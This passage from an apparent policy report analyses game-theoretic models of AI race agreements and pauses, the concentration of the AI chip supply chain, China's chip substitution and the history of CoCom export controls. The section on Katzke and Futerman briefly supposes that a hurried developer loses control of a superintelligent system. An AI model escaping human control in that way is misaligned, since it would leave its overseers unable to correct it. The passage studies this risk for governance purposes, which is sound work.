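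Whether both sides want the pact depends on the size of the gap between them. If the ordinary benefits of a discovery are small, any sufficiently large gap will prevent a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the pact or gives up without one. If the benefits are moderate, a distant laggard would keep researching to get them, and the pact may hold only for intermediate gaps. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and the leader has little reason to keep sharing with one that is far behind. If the benefits are very large, the pact will not hold whatever the size of the gap.

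In one numerical example, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would race, and at three or more, the leader would stop sharing. A larger penalty for losing the race can make this kind of pact easier to sustain. The example sets the penalty at 4 per period, and reducing it to 1 makes the pact fail at every gap because the leader then has too little to fear from a race.

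A cash payment to the laggard would sometimes work where sharing knowledge would not. But the gap widens while the laggard stands still, so the leader may eventually be far enough ahead to stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

Stafford and Trager count lifting export controls as one form of sharing. Delivering chips to the laggard would also preserve its ability to race, but the laggard could use them for the forbidden research. Rented computing power that the leader could switch off would probably work more like a cash payment.

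Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly for the pact to hold. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the pact still holds for some parameter values, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This version always has some risk of collapse, because a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share and will appear to be cheating.

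The bargain depends on the laggard being willing to concede the most important technology to its rival. The draft's main example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and secured a right to civilian nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant this as a trade. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that minor powers under a great power's nuclear protection will take risks that the great powers would not. A pact of this kind may therefore suit the United States and India better than the United States and China. The IAEA provides technical help and inspections under the nuclear treaty, but the model has no such agency, and the threat of a race is enough to enforce the pact.

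### When a pause serves each state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The states choose once and at the same time. Pausing removes all risk, whereas a state that races gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

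C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))p − 1.

Here p is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

For two equally capable states (p = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of 1.59. A mutual pause is therefore stable if both governments regard catastrophe as at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. At lower values, both race. A second formula gives 8.86 as the point at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between the two values, each state does what it expects the other to do.

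A capability gap makes the laggard more reluctant to pause, because racing ahead while the leader waits is its best chance of winning. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the laggard keeps to a mutual pause only if C is at least 2.79. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. Between equals, reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for C from 1.59 to 0.81.

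The argument rests on favorable assumptions about pausing. If both states pause, they face no risk of catastrophe, and one of them still gains superintelligence safely. Such a pause is a delay for safety work that is certain to succeed, which is easier to accept than a lasting ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits that began in 2023. This evidence indicates growing concern, but it does not establish whether any government's C is above 1.59.

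In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a more confident conclusion by accepting the premises of those who want the United States to race, chiefly that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to fall permanently behind might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A hurried developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overthrow their own government.

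Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They argue that an agreement could therefore work even if verification were far from perfect.

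Another example in their paper implies a much stricter standard. They imagine a US government on the verge of building superintelligence, which sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The government considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would have held back only if it had been at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build it.

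### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Gan assumes that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman assume a trust dilemma, in which a state does best when both hold back. The last column below changes one of Gan's inputs, the chance of catastrophe when only one country races, from 20 to 35 per cent.

| Payoff to a state | Gan | Katzke and Futerman | Gan, with the higher risk |
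|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 3.2 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Both hold back (R) | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Both race (P) | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back alone (S) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |

The higher risk turns Gan's prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, because T falls just below R. A country that expected its partner to comply would then have no reason to cheat. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether supremacy, given the danger of pursuing it, is worth more to a government than a shared pause. Roussel and colleagues obtain both games from one model, in which equally matched states face a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59 and a trust dilemma when it is between 1.59 and 8.86. They also cite a 2026 RAND model that combines the two views.

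The distinction matters for verification because inspectors in a trust dilemma mainly have to reassure governments that already want to comply, while in a prisoner's dilemma they have to catch a cheat in time for the other side to respond. A government cannot observe its rival's payoffs, and it would lose badly if it wrongly assumed that the rival shared its fear of catastrophe, so it would be safer to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma. However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and omits this risk, so the full burden of monitoring is probably greater.

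Greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. The risks in Gan's payoffs are milder than those in the underlying scenario, where an open race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With the scenario's risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than join such a race. Its threat to restart would be empty, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of the scenario's 75 per cent, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth too little to justify the monitoring. The problem of an empty threat does not arise in Katzke and Futerman's model, because in its payoffs a state would always rather race than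 be left behind.

### What the first defector gains

An agreement can also fail because the first state to break it gets a head start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in means of proving or restricting how their owners use them, put this head start at the centre of a simple model. Two great powers or blocs each keep an agreement or secretly break it, and the discovery of a breach starts an open race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Let V be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. The agreement is stable when

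V(1 − d)q < 1.

If a state values winning at V = 1.5 and d is 0.1, it would break the agreement only if it thought its probability of winning, q, was above 0.74, or odds of about three to one. Quick detection keeps q near 0.5. If the state values winning at 2, however, the limit on q falls to 0.56, and even a small head start would tempt it to break the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie add that a high enough chance of catastrophe makes the agreement stable regardless of the head start. They give the threshold as 1/V, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/V. If V is 1.5, the threshold is one in three, not two in three.

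The head start depends partly on whether the chips only report how their owners use them or also block forbidden uses. If they only report, a state that discovers a breach can immediately put all its compute into the race. This keeps q low, but the race that follows could be very fast. Chips that block forbidden uses prevent most breaches, but a state that bypassed the block might gain a large lead because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

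By the same inequality, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from staying out, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement, so it would not join. If it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, it would expect 0.96 and would join. The laggard could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader.

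The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes these agreements look more stable than they probably are. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

### More than two states

Gan's argument about timing would still hold with more countries, since growing compute shortens the time to respond to a breach by any of them. But a larger agreement would be harder to sustain, because its monitoring would have to deter the most tempted member and cost no more than the least committed member was willing to pay. Adding a member could raise the level of monitoring needed and lower the acceptable cost. It could not ease either requirement unless the new member reduced what the others had to pay.

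Trust is also harder to establish in a group. Suppose five states decide independently whether to pause, and a single defector is enough to ruin the pause. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, each state would have to believe that each of its four partners was at least 58 per cent likely to show restraint, compared with 11 per cent when it has only one partner. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect additional players to leave less room for a moratorium. The exchange of knowledge for restraint is the hardest to extend to more states, because a leader facing two laggards at different distances might be willing to share with only one of them. The first defector's head start should still be important in a larger group, although the limit of 0.74 would no longer apply.

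Unlike Barrett's model, none of the five models allows for free riding by states outside the agreement. They also leave out suppliers such as the Netherlands, which could withhold the chipmaking machines that a cheating state would need. The models reflect concentrated supply only indirectly, through the size of a lead or the growth of compute.

None of these models has been tested against data, and governments have not yet agreed to any limit on AI training that could provide it. Roussel and colleagues and Aarne and Petrie base their risks of catastrophe on surveys of researchers' opinions. Gan takes several key timings and risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values placed on survival and control. The direction of a result is therefore more credible than its size, as with the repeated game.

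## Measuring the chip supply chain and the bargaining power it gives

Analysts can measure much of the chip supply chain directly, whereas the models of an AI race rest on guesses about what governments value. They usually count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper processing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

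### The shares at each stage

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI development, uses customs records to estimate where the chips end up. Epoch AI's longer study of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, covers memory and packaging. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) has figures on Taiwan's plants and China's minerals. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports on the lithography machines in China. For lithography, memory and packaging, the table lists suppliers instead of percentages, because so few firms can do the work that their exact shares matter less.

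| Stage | Who supplies or holds it | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US): over 60% of the world's AI compute | 2026 | Stanford HAI |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands): the only maker | May 2026 | Stimson Center |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML the main maker; over 300 DUV machines thought to be running in China | October 2026 | IO+ |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan: about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | May 2026 | Stimson Center |
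| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), for Nvidia's chips | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Installed AI compute | US 72%, China about 10% of the compute added since 2022 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Refining of gallium and germanium | China: almost all | May 2026 | Stimson Center |
| Refining of critical minerals generally, including rare earths | China: near monopoly | May 2026 | Stimson Center |

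Estimates of installed compute depend on how it is counted. An earlier count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI gave the United States about three quarters of the total in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, so the lower Chinese figure in the table may reflect a different way of counting. Shares by location also differ from shares by ownership. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of their data centres are abroad. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad. By November 2026 Washington had extended its controls to some of the overseas data centres that serve them, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

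Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million, or 12 per cent of Stanford HAI's world figure, which agrees fairly well with the table.

These shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the world stock in Stanford HAI's report. A country that lost access to new chips would therefore fall far behind within a year or two, even if it kept all its existing chips.

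### How a share becomes leverage

A large market share gives a government leverage only if buyers have few substitutes and need a long time to develop others. The government must also be able and willing to block sales.

Suppose a country gains 10 units of value a month from imported chips. If it lost its main supplier, other suppliers could cover 40 per cent of its needs at once, and replacing the rest would take 24 months. The country would lose 10 × 0.6 × 24 = 144 units. If replacement took only six months, it would lose 36, even though the supplier's initial market share would be the same. A stockpile that covered the first year of the shortfall would halve the 24-month loss to 72.

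A country's share of supply can be a misleading guide to its bargaining power. Qatar produced 34 per cent of the world's helium, a gas that chip plants need, yet the war in Iran severely restricted supplies by halting that production. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but this gives it little leverage by itself because other countries can put up buildings much more easily than they can get the chips to fill them.

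Replacing existing sources of advanced chips and rare earths is slow. By May 2026, TSMC was operating one of its six planned plants in Arizona, while the Trump administration wanted domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Japan has spent about 15 years building a supply of rare earths outside China.

Governments also differ in their willingness to block sales. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, but it allowed sales of many DUV machines. ASML's sales to Chinese customers are worth up to $9 billion, according to IO+. The United States restricted Nvidia's sales to China and later permitted some in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A buyer that has seen such reversals may reasonably doubt that a cut-off will last.

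### Weaponized interdependence

When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) attribute this kind of power to the structure of economic networks. New members of a network tend to connect to the nodes, such as banks, that already have the most ties, so a few nodes become hubs that everyone else needs. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that the hubs can be used for coercion.

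Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank without access to SWIFT would struggle to do business abroad.

Farrell and Newman write that a government can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut off an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies suited to the task. If several states have hubs, they may have to act together. In finance, the United States and its allies could use both effects as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information alone, but it lacked the domestic institutions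 to demand the exclusion of other states.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its network position for a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". The last phrase is important for chips because a buyer that can build its own supply chain is no longer contained in that system.

The chip industry meets the conditions unevenly. The United States has a capable agency in the Bureau of Industry and Security, but most of the manufacturing hubs are in allied territory. It has to persuade other governments where the foreign direct product rule does not reach those hubs, or where using the rule would damage an alliance.

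Chip supply also differs from SWIFT in why users stay. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so a rival network would have to attract many banks at once. Nvidia benefits similarly because programmers write for its CUDA software. But a new chip factory does not need many customers to switch at once. It needs machines, engineers and money, and a government can provide at least the money. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet in detail but had only anecdotal evidence on supply chains, so their expectation of lasting imbalance may apply less well to factories.

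Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected imbalances in such networks to shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman replied that networks reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, but conceded that they may change later. One of their historical examples fits Keohane and Nye's view. Before the First World War, Britain nearly monopolised the communications infrastructure of international trade, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless.

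The panopticon effect could help with verification as well as coercion. Chip designers, TSMC and the cloud companies know a lot about who buys compute, and trade records can add to this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But a supplier sees only the name on the order, so Huawei was able to obtain about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company.

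### Dividing the gain among suppliers

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to estimate how much each member of a coalition could claim. Imagine the members joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each member's value is the average of what it adds when it joins. If v(S) is what a group S can achieve alone and there are n members, member i receives

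φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum taken over every group S that does not include i.

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan can together produce a gain of 1 by restricting advanced chips, but any two of them achieve nothing. The three states can join in six orders. The last to join adds the whole gain, and each state is last in two of the six, so each gets 1/3.

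Now suppose South Korea can fully replace Taiwan. Four states can join in 24 orders. Taiwan adds something only if the United States and the Netherlands have already joined and South Korea has not. This happens in two orders, so Taiwan gets 2/24, or 1/12. South Korea gets the same. The United States and the Netherlands split the remaining 10/12, getting 5/12 each.

| | United States | Netherlands | Taiwan | South Korea |
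|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first three indispensable | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| South Korea can fully replace Taiwan | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Taiwan loses three quarters of its share although its own factories are unchanged. South Korea gains only a third of what Taiwan loses, and the rest goes to the two states that still have no substitute. Taiwan and South Korea could recover some of Taiwan's loss by bargaining as one, because together they would be indispensable and get 1/3, or 1/6 each. If the other two states could instead play them off freely against each other, competition might drive both shares to zero.

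South Korea is currently far from able to replace Taiwan's contribution in full. If it could replace only a fraction f, Taiwan's share would be 1/3 − f/4, or about 0.31 when f is 0.1. The 10 per cent of advanced chips made outside Taiwan is only a rough guide to f, because f depends on what South Korean plants could make within a useful time.

The example assumes that a state loses nothing by refusing to agree, which is rarely true. If the Netherlands lost 0.2 whenever the three states failed to agree, perhaps because Washington penalised ASML, its share would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and the other two would get 2/5 each. If the Netherlands instead kept Chinese sales worth 0.2 when talks failed, its share would rise to about 0.47.

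Military dependence matters even more in Taiwan's case. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack, so a quarrel over chips could do it far more harm than lost sales. The United States in turn relies on Taiwan's factories, which gives it a reason to protect the island. People in Taiwan call this the silicon shield, and the Stimson Center reports that American efforts to move chipmaking to the United States have weakened Taiwanese trust in it. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI industries, and their government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. TSMC has commercial reasons to build near its largest customers, but Taiwan was also under pressure to agree, and an equal division of the gain gives little idea of how much.

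The value also assumes that members can divide the gain like money. But a slower Chinese AI programme might be worth a great deal to the United States and little to the Netherlands, and ASML would bear most of the Dutch cost.

### Whether leverage decays with use

China's response to the controls is a test of Sastry and colleagues' warning about rival supply chains. After losing access to EUV machines, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Their engineers can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than the machines normally produce. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it lets SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

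Early production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips makes China look more self-sufficient than it was. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (individual pieces of processed silicon) from Taiwan's TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

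SMIC has since expanded. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates its capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to get millions of Ascend dies. But production is still slow. An Ascend chip takes about eight months from starting the wafer to packaging, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

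Memory is now the tighter limit. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expected this stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, using memory from several sources.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, of a slower kind |
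| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth |

These chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The share would reach 6 per cent at most, even at the extremes of the estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggled quantities are speculative, because they are based partly on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenues.

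China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), although higher memory prices explain part of the rise.

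More memory would not soon close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI compared Nvidia with a Huawei that used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce almost 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory, but its better chips would get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. It would then produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei, whose output would be roughly a million H100-equivalents a year.

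Chinese firms depend on some foreign machines more than others. They can import most of the tools for bonding chips on top of one another, a technique that Huawei hopes will compensate for its coarser printing. They are also developing replacements, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. Advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, are much harder to replace. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese efforts to develop them to produce results until after 2030, so it expects SMIC to remain at the 5-to-7-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade.

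Estimates of China's home market give a different impression. IDC, a market research firm, counted 2.0 million AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, with Nvidia at 34 per cent and Huawei at 28 per cent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of high-end chip sales over the whole year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). The investment research firm Bernstein puts Nvidia's legal sales at 8 per cent of the market.

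Different definitions explain some of this. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included, and Bernstein excluded smuggled chips. But TrendForce's forecast of 5 million high-end Chinese chips in 2026 is larger than the entire market of about 4.8 million implied by IDC's growth forecast, so the two series should not be combined.

Bernstein also expects Chinese supply to meet 39 per cent of domestic demand in 2026 and to exceed that demand by 2028 (Chuang 2026, *Nvidia's China Market Share Falls to 8%*, in Chinese). This could be true even if Epoch AI is right about Huawei's total output, because a country can fully supply its own market and still have far less compute than its rival. Chinese buyers still want the best American chips, and smugglers reportedly sell servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for about $1 million each, well above the normal price.

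These estimates suggest that leverage has weakened more in some areas than in others. China can now make usable AI chips without EUV machines, and its need for foreign memory should fall considerably by 2028, but the gap in total computing power has barely begun to close. It is uncertain how much of the substitution the controls caused. According to an analysis Chuang reports, they created forced demand for Chinese chips. But Beijing also restricts imports of Nvidia chips that Washington permits, and it might have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls.

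### The argument over chips as a lever

In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung describes advanced chips and the tools for making them as arguably the most critical part of AI development. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as many advanced chips as China, somewhat more than the seven-to-one ratio implied by Epoch AI's figures for each country's share. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together control almost every critical stage of production. Chung wants to preserve this advantage by restricting sales of older immersion DUV machines throughout China, because current rules allow them if the buyer says it will not use them for advanced chips.

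Chung also prefers renting compute to selling chips. Renting would let Washington keep some leverage after each transaction, because an American cloud company can cut off a tenant, while a sold chip keeps working after relations break down. Selling lithography machines also preserves some leverage, because they need maintenance and spare parts. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would try to end that servicing in China. Critics of the bill think Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them.

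Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are a poor source of bargaining power. Smugglers already move them through third countries. Developers can get more from the hardware they have, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors. Countries may also benefit more from using cheaper models widely than from training the largest ones. Allies also cannot plan around American rules when a new administration scraps those of the last.

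The DeepSeek example is weaker than it first appears. Epoch AI reports that the company later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More efficient algorithms also help developers who have more chips. Chatham House's objection about smuggling is stronger. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, enforcement failures have substantially reduced the effect of the controls. The middle estimate is still less than 4 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total.

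The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Chung describes haphazard enforcement and wants closer work with allies. Chatham House expects controls to remain a key tool and wants to add limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. Those additions would also depend on cooperation between countries, because users could avoid one country's rules by going to another.

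The disagreement over whether Washington should ever trade the controls away matters more for an agreement. Chung warns against using them as a simple concession in a trade deal. That may be sound advice for keeping a lead, but it rules out offering China chips in return for limits on training.

Such an offer could be valuable. Five per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, which would more than double what Huawei was expected to produce. In 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million, the same share would be about five times Huawei's output using only Chinese memory. The offer would grow relative to Chinese production, even as China became better able to manage without it. Its value would depend on how much Beijing wanted American chips and whether it trusted Washington to keep supplying them.

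### Fewer parties and more vetoes

Because supply is concentrated, very few governments could control compute. Three or four suppliers can block the most advanced chips, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent of the compute added since 2022. Five American companies own most of the world's compute, so officials would deal with relatively few large owners.

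Each indispensable government also has a veto. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 90 per cent chance of staying in an arrangement each year, independently of the others, and none returns after leaving. The chance that all three remain after five years is 21 per cent. A fourth state that can replace one of them raises the chance of a working arrangement to 29 per cent. The substitute that reduced Taiwan's bargaining power in the Shapley example therefore also makes the arrangement more durable. A substitute outside the coalition, such as a competitive Chinese supplier, would make it less durable.

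China also has chokepoints, so it and the United States can threaten each other's supplies. Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. In the two countries' recent truce, the United States suspended one of its restrictions in exchange for a pause in Chinese controls on rare earths. Mutual threats can keep supplies moving because each government expects retaliation if it blocks them. These threats are less likely to restrain AI training, since neither country has to limit its own compute to keep receiving the other's goods.

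The balance would also change as each side replaced what it buys from the other. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which favours Washington for now. If Bernstein is right that Chinese supply will exceed domestic demand by 2028, China could stop fearing a chip cut-off while the United States and its allies still needed Chinese minerals. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, the threat to withhold advanced chips would remain serious until at least 2030. Once either side could do without the other's supplies, a deal that relied on mutual threats to cut them off would need new terms, or the parties would need another reason to comply.

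## Case histories: export-control groups and chip agreements, 1949 to today

For 44 years the United States and its allies jointly withheld technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee with no founding treaty and hardly any staff. That committee is the closest precedent for joint controls on chips. Four later groups still coordinate controls on weapons technology, and two trade agreements on electronics used other approaches.

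### How CoCom worked

The United States and six European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953, and by 1990 there were 17 members. The founders probably never wrote down their agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Members had a gentlemen's agreement to follow the group's unanimous decisions when licensing exports. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991) explains that NATO governments worried about the legality of a peacetime embargo, and that secrecy protected them from critics at home. When the United States tried to base CoCom on a treaty in the 1980s, European delegates said their parliaments would not approve it.

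Governments sent mid-level diplomats and technical specialists to sit on the committee, which met in Paris all year round. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Budget and Finances of the Coordinating Committee* (1960) describes a staff that worked either under US State Department rules or on improvised terms with the chairman that gave them no guarantees. Browning (1988) reported in *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting* that the small staff then had its offices in an annex of the US embassy.

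CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with possible military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed machine to a communist country applied to its own government. That government could then ask the other members for an exception, which any one of them could block.

In practice the members approved most requests. They considered 1,087 in 1977 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American firms were also the largest source of requests, because they led the world in computers. Raanan puts the exceptions approved from 1971 to 1975 at $590 million, less than 1 per cent of the members' exports to the countries under embargo.

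A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale the others had refused. Members did this only about a dozen times in 30 years, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that they more often kept awkward cases from the committee, so the low number makes compliance look better than it was. Britain, for example, did not bring the Harrier jet sale to the committee when it first proposed selling the planes to China.

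At first, US aid gave the allies a strong reason to go along with Washington. In 1949 aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted until 1994.

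The allies had their own reasons to value CoCom. Some West German officials thought that, without it, Japan would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the CoCom list as a reason to refuse if China pressed it to sell ships or aircraft. French and German officials said that companies watched their foreign rivals for forbidden sales, which gave the group some free monitoring.

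Members also reduced the burden by shortening the industrial list. It grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958. The list was longer again in the 1970s, and Raanan reports that members cut it to 78 items in 1990.

The list shrank slowly because a single member could block the removal of an item. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) recommended requiring unanimity to add items but not to remove them. It argued that members would claim to support a control they no longer believed in but enforce it loosely.

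### The Soviet pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s West European firms had contracts to equip a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to West Germany and its neighbours. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made the equipment under American licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) traces the claim of legal authority over foreign firms to a clause, required since the early 1950s, in which foreign buyers of American technology promised to follow US rules on resale. The United States makes a similar claim under its foreign direct product rule for chips.

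The United States had found a real chokepoint, because General Electric had designed the turbines and, of its European licensees, only the French firm Alsthom could make the rotors. But the United States did not control the factories or the governments that could order them to deliver. The French government announced that its companies would go ahead with the sales, and the other European governments concerned indicated that they would not comply either. The German firm AEG-Kanis had a contract worth $265 million, and its parent company risked bankruptcy without it.

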